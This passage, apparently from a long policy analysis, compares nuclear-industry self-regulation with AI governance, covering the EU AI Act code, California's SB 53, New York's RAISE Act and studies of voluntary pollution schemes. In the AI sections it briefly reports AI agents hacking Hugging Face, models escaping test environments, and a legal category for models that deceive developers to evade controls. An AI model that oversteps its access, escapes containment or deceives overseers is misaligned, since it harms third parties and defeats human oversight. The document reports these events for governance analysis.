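In March 2002 the operators of Davis-Besse, where the first valve had stuck and the warning had gone unheeded, found a hole in the steel lid of their reactor. Boric acid from cooling water that leaked through cracks had eaten away the metal. Nuclear Engineering International gives the hole's size as four inches by five, and six inches deep. Only a thin stainless steel liner still held back the pressurised water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, calls this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

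The corrosion had been evident since at least 1998. On its usual schedule, INPO would have sent at least one team to the plant in the meantime. The public can't see what the inspectors wrote, but the inspectors did not get the leak fixed. A task force concluded in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience. Similar corrosion had occurred twice in 1987, and INPO was founded to pass on that kind of warning.

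The NRC did no better, since it had let Davis-Besse delay the shutdown during which workers found the hole. Two inspectors are safer than one only if neither relies too much on the other. INPO and the NRC work closely enough that they prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) together. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also cited the industry's strong safety culture in defending a plan to reduce the NRC's own inspections. Using INPO's success to justify fewer NRC inspections looks risky, because both organizations fell short at Davis-Besse.

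### An INPO for AI

Several writers want AI companies to copy the nuclear industry. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' association. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, October 2026) calls AI companies "hostages of one another" and the nuclear industry's approach a blueprint. According to a Lawfare podcast, Sam Altman has suggested something close to nuclear governance, while Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, prefers a body modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's regulator.

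INPO began with several advantages. Its members were few and shared a fate, they ran similar plants and did not compete for customers, and a strong regulator backed it.

**Few firms.** AI looks well placed because it has fewer firms to coordinate. More than 50 American utilities had nuclear plants or were building them when INPO began, while only six companies signed the September accord. Every major American lab except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, according to Lawfare. But INPO covered every American plant, whereas an American AI body would not cover Chinese developers, whose best models are only some months behind. Newcomers may also stay away. Most of the companies now hoping to build reactors have never built one, and Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026.

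**A shared fate.** Trout argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole sector. It could, but so far trouble at one lab has not done much harm to the others. When Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models, its rivals' models stayed on sale. Bhardwaj also describes a different kind of hostage-taking, in which one company's recklessness makes others feel compelled to follow. A lab that fears falling behind therefore has a reason to copy a reckless rival, whereas a utility had a reason to restrain one. The utilities also founded INPO only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

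Competition would probably make peer inspection harder for AI labs than it was for nuclear utilities. In the 1980s most utilities were local monopolies, so a company in Ohio could lend its best engineer to inspect a plant in Georgia without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could come home with valuable training methods. Competition need not end peer inspection, since INPO survived after many plants began selling power in competitive markets in the 1990s. But those plants all sold the same product, whereas technical secrets are a large part of what an AI lab sells. An AI body could instead employ full-time inspectors, limit them to security and monitoring, and bar them from working for a lab for a year or two afterwards. It would then lose some of the current, practical knowledge that INPO gets from visiting experts.

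Nearly all American reactors were of two basic types and changed little between inspections. AI developers release new models every few months, so a visit every two years would miss several of them. But some problems recur across labs, such as models getting out of test environments. A confidential system for sharing warnings about such problems is probably the part of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that AI companies could copy most easily, because it requires neither grades nor visits by rivals.

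AI has no regulator equivalent to the NRC. Trout stresses that the NRC can revoke a plant's licence and that the threat of more regulation helps keep self-regulation going. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly says the September accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. If inspectors found a lapse at an AI company as serious as operators sleeping in a nuclear control room, they could write to the company's board. The Commerce Department might then use export controls, as it did against Anthropic, but it has published no standard for when it would do so.

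Trout suggests that compulsory insurance against catastrophic AI accidents could do part of the regulator's job, because an insurer would insist on minimum safeguards before covering a lab. But Three Mile Island had liability insurance before its accident. Trout replies that a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, should be better at making them look after their common interests. Yet Peach Bottom's insurer, NEIL, was a mutual, and it had asked for INPO's reports on the plant as a condition of cover. Philadelphia Electric agreed in November 1984, more than two years before the NRC had to shut the reactors down.

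## AI commitments with law behind them

The European Union, California and New York have turned some of AI companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. The EU went first with its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, meaning a model that can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable models have extra safety duties, which the Act states broadly and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains in detail.

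The arrangement is a form of co-regulation. AI companies helped shape the code, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act. A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act, much as Theramex still had to obey British medicines law after it left the drug industry's scheme.

### From "undue delay" to five days

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code replaces that phrase with deadlines, which normally run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

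| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model has broken into another firm's servers. Under the Act alone, it could investigate until April and argue that the delay was necessary. Under the code, its first report is due by 6 March, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

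Companies can still argue about which breaches are "serious". But the AI Office can take a position and fine a company that ignores it, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. The meaning of "serious" should therefore become clearer as cases accumulate.

The code is looser on how much risk is too much. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, and they decide what is acceptable, as they did under the Seoul commitments. However, they must give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, which can question the risk levels they chose.

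### Who signed, and what signing buys

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its policy chief, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

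According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories benefit from "increased trust", while companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply. Meta therefore has to devise its own way of meeting each duty and persuade the AI Office that its approach is good enough. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

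Signing the code gives a company a clear way to comply with the Act, but it is not a full defence. Under the Act, only formal European technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and the code is not one of them. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) describes the benefit of signing as legal certainty, but signatories can still be found in breach.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Refusing to sign the code does not reduce Meta's exposure to these fines, so a company gains much less by staying out than it would under a purely voluntary agreement.

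### How the text changed

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

Parts of the code became weaker during drafting. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of a highly capable model had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider. The final code names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more say over which of these to examine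 further.

The code still requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the signatory searches for evaluators and can't find any. A company could use the second exception after only a half-hearted search, so the code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a proper one.

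Companies and advocacy groups both complained. Kaplan had called the requirements in an earlier draft unworkable, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the drafting in March 2025 because it thought the code did too little to protect access to reliable information. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, objected that AI developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge. These complaints don't prove that the experts found the right balance, but the experts published each draft, so outsiders can see when the discrimination duty changed.

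### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Companies generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The delay mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, 12 days before the enforcement powers began. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. On 31 July the Commission said it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo).

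The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most capable models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had left out some developers it was already in close contact with (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). A company that ignores such a request or answers it misleadingly can be fined for that alone.

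In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could rely on that exemption for the unreleased model that took part in the attack, but less easily for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

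There are no reports so far of the AI Office fining anyone. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is more than the 20 or so people the SEC had watching five investment banks before 2008, but the unit has to understand models that change every few months. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's early choices will decide whether developers take the code seriously. Four months of questions and warnings are not enough to judge whether they will.

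The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the amendment does not seem to have changed these duties. According to 高, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on the original date.

### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

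California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener based a new bill on it.

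Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about certain safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

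Legislators softened the bill shortly before they passed it. According to the California Legislature's analysis (2025), they dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the top penalty from $10 million, and made some types of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. Business groups still objected that a company might have to pay $1 million over a paperwork error.

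### Whether the law rewards loose frameworks

According to the legislature's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company can be penalised for breaking its own framework, so a stricter framework carries more legal risk.

Suppose one lab promises in its framework to have three outside groups test every model, and another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". Both release a model without any outside tests. The first could owe $1 million under SB 53, while the second has done nothing illegal. A cautious lawyer at the first lab would suggest copying the second lab's wording. The law allows this if the lab publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

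A company can also keep its stricter promises outside the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic's SB 53 framework is a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company could probably break a promise in the policy without breaking the state's rule on frameworks. A misleading public statement about its risks or its compliance could still break the law, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

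*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company must report what an assessment finds, but no rule sets a minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to look less carefully or not at all.

Companies also have reasons to avoid vague frameworks. Customers, journalists and rival labs can read them, and an obviously empty one would attract criticism. Companies that signed the European code must meet its terms if they want to sell in Europe, regardless of what their California frameworks say. The $1 million penalty is also too small to make a large company rewrite its promises, since it is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that the framework rule covers. The small penalty makes SB 53 less likely to encourage vagueness, but also less likely to stop a company from breaking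 a promise that has become expensive.

Nobody has yet compared frameworks from before and after January 2026 closely enough to show which effect is stronger. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and the change was in its voluntary policy.

### The first two tests of SB 53

The first accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the watchdog the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The same group had noticed the White House commitments missing from Anthropic's website. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber abilities as "high", and its framework appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long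 periods. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

This dispute shows how a legal duty can depend on the way a company words its commitments. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But they also hesitate to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would help it. A court applying SB 53 would have to choose between these approaches, and choosing the second would give OpenAI less reason to write clearly.

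The Hugging Face hack was a much bigger test of the law, which did not cover it. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition was the hardest to meet. They point out that a company has to report an incident only if it meets such conditions, but officials may need the report to find out whether it does.

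The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI also let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but it limited them to 18 days of activity and had them agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack.

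That doubt follows from the law's design. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because nobody systematically checks whether companies follow their frameworks. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) reported that the state's justice department expected to need eight staff for the work. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws, but agrees that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents.

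OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a stronger bill that includes "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

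### New York, Illinois and the federal threat

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to model it more closely on SB 53. It still gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The law is due to take effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

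CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that Illinois's recently approved SB 315 requires outside evaluation, which California and New York both considered but dropped.

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025 and dropped it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considers burdensome. None of this has repealed SB 53, but the pressure gives states a reason to copy one another, since companies have less reason to complain about a patchwork of laws if the laws are similar. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes this point in favour of RAISE, which it says "harmonizes directly with existing rules".

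If Congress made SB 53 the national standard and barred states from going beyond it, companies could still write loose frameworks, and Illinois could no longer require evaluations. The California Legislature prepared for a better outcome by including a clause in SB 53 that lets the state accept federal incident reporting rules in place of its own if they are equivalent or stricter.

### Whether voluntary promises led to these laws

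Lawmakers clearly borrowed from the voluntary promises, as a comparison with the Seoul commitments shows.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Act and code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Give one to the AI Office; publish a summary where necessary | Publish one and follow it |
| Who sets the limits on risk | The company | The company, but the AI Office can question them | The company |
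| If a model exceeds the limits | Don't release it | Don't release it | Do what the framework says |
| Outside testing | Consider it | Required, with exceptions | Disclose whether it took place |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's sponsors wrote that its framework rule was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made". Anthropic supported the bill because it would formalise what Anthropic and other labs already did. Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition could push labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. That argument looks stronger now that Anthropic has weakened its own promise to pause, although SB 53 would also let a lab weaken its framework.

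A law can borrow the content of a voluntary promise without having been passed because of it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the voluntary agreements on frontier AI, and European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. California legislators passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the later SB 53, when only a few companies had published frameworks. The promises probably made SB 53 easier to pass, because companies found it hard to call a duty unworkable when they already claimed to be meeting it.

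Some evidence suggests that the voluntary approach could have displaced law in Europe. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the planned duties for general-purpose models with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without penalties. Their proposal failed, but the Act's reliance on a code owes something to the same idea. The evidence that voluntary commitments delayed law is weaker in California, where two prominent arguments against SB 1047 did not depend on companies' promises to behave well. Eight members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto the bill called its concerns "hypothetical", and Newsom objected that it singled out large models without considering how people used them.

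The promises seem to have had more influence on how far the laws went. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. California and New York left out audits, shutdown requirements and bans on release, which went beyond what most companies had accepted. Industry lobbying could have produced the same result without voluntary commitments, so the promises may only have shown legislators how much regulation companies would accept. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 suggests that companies can come to accept more, but it took the hacking of another company to prompt that request.

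## What studies of many voluntary schemes found

It is too early to compare the results of frontier AI laws with those of voluntary promises. In pollution control, however, governments and industries have run hundreds of voluntary schemes since the 1990s, and researchers have looked for patterns across many of them.

### A review of 161 schemes

The largest review is *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), which McCarthy and Morling wrote for the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity. It covers 161 schemes, over half of them in the European Union. McCarthy and Morling searched the web for schemes and scored each one low, medium or high on up to three points: whether it met its targets, whether those targets were ambitious, and whether enough firms took part.

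Eighty-two percent of the schemes scored low on at least one measure. Of those with enough information to judge, 64 percent scored low on meeting targets, 78 percent on ambition and 57 percent on participation.

The scoring can understate a scheme's effect. In an example from the review, half an industry joins a scheme with a 20 percent target, four-fifths of those firms meet it, and everyone else does nothing, so the industry's pollution falls by 8 percent. But a scheme scores zero for participation if no more than half the firms join. This scheme's overall impact score would therefore also be zero, because it is the three scores multiplied together. The review may also overstate some schemes' effects, since some of its results come from the industries' own reports. Only 30 percent of the schemes could be scored for ambition.

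The RSPB campaigns for environmental regulation, and McCarthy worked in its Policy and Advocacy Department, so the charity had an interest in the result. But the review lists all the schemes' scores, so critics can check them. Its findings also fit those of an earlier study, in which Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of American programmes in 2008 and found that members did not improve significantly more than non-members. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Darnall partly blamed weak goals, because companies outside a programme may have set themselves harder ones.

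Schemes did better when they were backed by a credible threat of regulation or by an existing law or tax. About 34 percent of these schemes had no low score on any point assessed, compared with 8 percent of the rest. This fits the bargaining models, but the evidence is rough because the RSPB had information about such pressures for only 39 percent of the schemes and grouped the others with schemes that had no such pressure.

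McCarthy and Morling advise against relying on voluntary schemes where risks are irreversible or poorly understood. This advice follows from how few schemes combined high participation with demanding targets, but they don't test it separately. Frontier AI arguably poses both kinds of risk.

### Seven programmes in more depth

*Reality Check* (Morgenstern and Pizer, 2007) brings together studies of seven voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan to estimate how much less participants polluted than they would have otherwise. Morgenstern and Pizer's summary in *Resources* (2007) puts the effects at between zero and 28 percent. The highest figure is for 33/50, the American programme on toxic chemicals. The other programmes dealt with energy or climate change and typically cut emissions by about 5 percent.

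Britain's climate agreements show that meeting a target can take little extra effort. Forty-eight industry associations accepted targets for energy use or carbon emissions, starting in 2001, and a firm that fell short could buy emission rights from one that had done better. Emissions in the first two years were well below the targets. But few firms bought rights, and the price was low. If the targets had been demanding, more firms would have needed to buy rights and the price should have risen. Morgenstern and Pizer conclude that the agreements achieved only modest reductions beyond what would have happened without them.

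Denmark's agreements carried a real penalty. Energy-intensive firms got back nearly all of a carbon tax if they agreed to an energy audit and made the improvements that would pay for themselves quickly enough. A firm that broke its agreement had to repay the whole rebate. Even so, the estimated savings were only 2 to 8 percent, and the upper figure comes from a study of few firms.

In the energy programmes, stronger incentives brought in far more participants but made only a small difference to how much each one cut. The British agreements covered about 12,000 sites, nearly all those eligible. Higher participation may also explain part of the RSPB's result, since its scores rise with participation.

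Morgenstern and Pizer still see a use for voluntary programmes where a law lacks political support or would take years to write, but they find it hard to recommend such programmes where the public wants a major change in behaviour.

### Why studies of 33/50 disagree

The 33/50 programme had exact national goals for its 17 toxic chemicals but set no targets for individual companies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to chief executives, and about 1,300 companies agreed to take part. They received certificates and good publicity, and could drop out without penalty. According to the EPA, releases had halved by 1994, a year early.

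Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, found that participation had no discernible effect. But *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* found that participating plants cut releases significantly faster than others. The raw figures in Vidovic and Khanna's study show how much the findings depend on which plants or companies researchers compare.

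| Comparison | Cut by participants, 1991–1995 | Cut by non-participants, 1991–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 368 companies listed on the stock market | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Plants of the 197 listed companies that joined | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Plants of all companies that joined | 52.3% | 39.5% |

Among listed companies, the participants did slightly worse than the others, but among all companies they did much better. Vidovic and Khanna recognised that listed companies might be unrepresentative, and also checked a larger sample.

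Researchers also disagree about what counts as taking part. The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants had made a commitment. In the data Bi and Khanna assembled for *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (2008), participating companies owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 of those plants had made a commitment. A study that treats all 5,832 as participants will make the programme look weaker if the other plants did nothing.

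Vidovic and Khanna avoided that problem by comparing plants within companies that had joined, but this raises another. Suppose a company tells ten plants to cut their releases, but only two of them write to the EPA. The other eight count as non-participants, so their cuts hide part of the programme's effect. The comparison measures the extra effect of a plant's own promise when its parent company has already made one.

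Other rules were also reducing the same pollution. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Bi and Khanna report that these two made up about 14 percent of releases in 1988 and fell by 86 percent, while the other 15 fell by 40 percent. The two therefore account for roughly a quarter of the total fall. *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) excluded these two chemicals and found cuts in some industries but not others. Companies also expected binding limits on the remaining chemicals under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act.

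The official total is even less informative because it counts cuts from 1988, and the EPA sent its first invitations in 1991. Companies could therefore claim credit for cuts they had made up to three years before the programme began. The programme may well have sped up the cuts at plants that made their own commitments, but it did not cause the whole halving of releases.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

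Under its Audit Policy, the EPA reduces or waives punitive fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out which of the plants that had committed to police themselves complied better afterwards.

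Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors often. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

The result about threats and the RSPB's result concern different things, though they seem to conflict. The prospect of a new law can push a whole industry to sign an agreement. A plant manager who promises regular audits to escape a penalty may have little reason to continue them once the threat has passed, whereas one who expects an inspection every year has a reason to keep going. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, adds that penalties still improve compliance generally, even though monitoring mattered more for these promises.

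*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that plants that policed themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The improvement appeared only at plants with clean records. Regulators also watched self-policing plants less closely. That is a sensible reward for plants that deserve it, but it could gradually remove the pressure that helps them keep their promise.

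All these plants had promised to obey laws that already bound them, and the EPA could send inspectors. Most voluntary AI commitments involve neither existing legal duties nor government inspectors. The nearest equivalent is California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but the state does not routinely inspect developers for compliance.

### The carmakers' exact promise

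In 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the EU to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. The agreement named the test procedure, and the European Commission published regular reports on progress. In 1999 EU governments told the Commission to propose a law if the industry was not going to keep its promise.

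The figures below for years through 1999 come from the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (2005), and the rest come from its *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010).

| Year | Grams per km | Year | Grams per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 185 | 2002 | 165.6 |
| 1996 | 183 | 2003 | 163.7 |
| 1997 | 180 | 2004 | 161.8 |
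| 1998 | 178 | 2005 | 161.1 |
| 1999 | 174 | 2006 | 160.8 |
| 2000 | 170.4 | 2007 | 158.1 |
| 2001 | 168.2 | 2008 | 153.3 |

The two series use slightly different data, and the later one omits a 0.7 percent correction for a change in the test. With that correction, the 2008 figure is about 152. The carmakers had delivered a little over 70 percent of the promised cut.

The agreement's interim target for 2003 was too easy, and ACEA reached it in 2000. Equal yearly steps towards 140 in 2008 would have brought the average down to about 157 in 2003, but it was still above 163. The carmakers had warned that progress would be slow at first, so a joint review could conclude that they had met all their obligations so far. By 2005, ACEA would promise only its best efforts to reach the final target.

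Public monitoring did not produce a quick response either. The campaign group Transport & Environment complained in its briefing *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* that the data for 2004 would appear about 20 months after the year ended. An unnamed EU source told Just Auto that people inside the Commission widely expected the carmakers to miss the target, but it was "politically incorrect to say it".

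ACEA had also promised only an average across all its members, so a company that made heavy cars that used a lot of fuel could leave it to others to cut emissions. The law the EU adopted in April 2009 gave each manufacturer its own limit, based on the weight of its cars, with fines for exceeding it. The EU designed the limits to bring the average for all new cars down to 130 grams by 2015.

Emissions then fell much faster. The average for all new cars in the EU dropped by about 1.9 grams a year from 2000 to 2007 and by about 5.3 a year from 2008 to 2012, when it reached 132.2, according to Pick-upau (2013). The law was only one cause. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) also credits record oil prices and new car taxes for the fuel-saving models of 2008, and buyers moved to smaller cars in 2009. The figures also come from laboratory tests, and the gap between laboratory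 and road emissions widened in these years, so the real improvement was smaller.

The carmakers broke their promise, and because the target was exact, they could not deny it. Transport & Environment says that recognition of this failure inspired the binding limits. A promise to build "cleaner cars" would have given the Commission a much weaker case. But the carmakers had gone more than ten years without a binding limit, and the eventual law was looser than the EU's own goal of 120 grams by 2010.

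### The missing comparison

To measure what a voluntary scheme achieved, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They usually estimate this by comparing members with non-members, but firms choose whether to join, which also complicated the Responsible Care studies. Public agencies can make the problem worse by selecting members. The EPA's Performance Track programme admitted only plants with good compliance records, so a simple comparison would have made the programme look more effective than it was. Coglianese and Nash, who studied Performance Track, warn of "severe limits" to schemes of its kind in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (The Regulatory Review, 2014).

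Studies that compare members with non-members can also underestimate a scheme's benefits if non-members learn from members. If a member chemical company publishes a cheaper way to recover a solvent and non-members copy it, pollution falls in both groups.

Researchers don't see a representative sample of schemes. A major failure such as LIBOR leads to investigations and court cases that produce thousands of pages of evidence, while a scheme that prevents trouble may leave nothing to study. The bias can also favour successful schemes. The RSPB found higher average scores for schemes on which it had more information, and suspected that successful schemes attract more detailed assessments.

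The hardest thing to establish is what law a scheme replaced, because emissions databases don't record how likely a law was to pass. As the bargaining models show, a scheme that cuts pollution can still leave the public worse off if it displaces a stronger law. Comparing members with non-members would show only the cut in pollution.

Binding rules are also difficult to assess. In *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, Fraas and Egorenkov (2018) examined five of the most expensive air pollution rules the EPA issued in the 1990s. They found important reductions in the printing and paper industries, but had to estimate them from changes around the time each rule appeared. It would therefore be unfair to compare the measured results of a voluntary scheme with those of a hypothetical law assumed to work perfectly.
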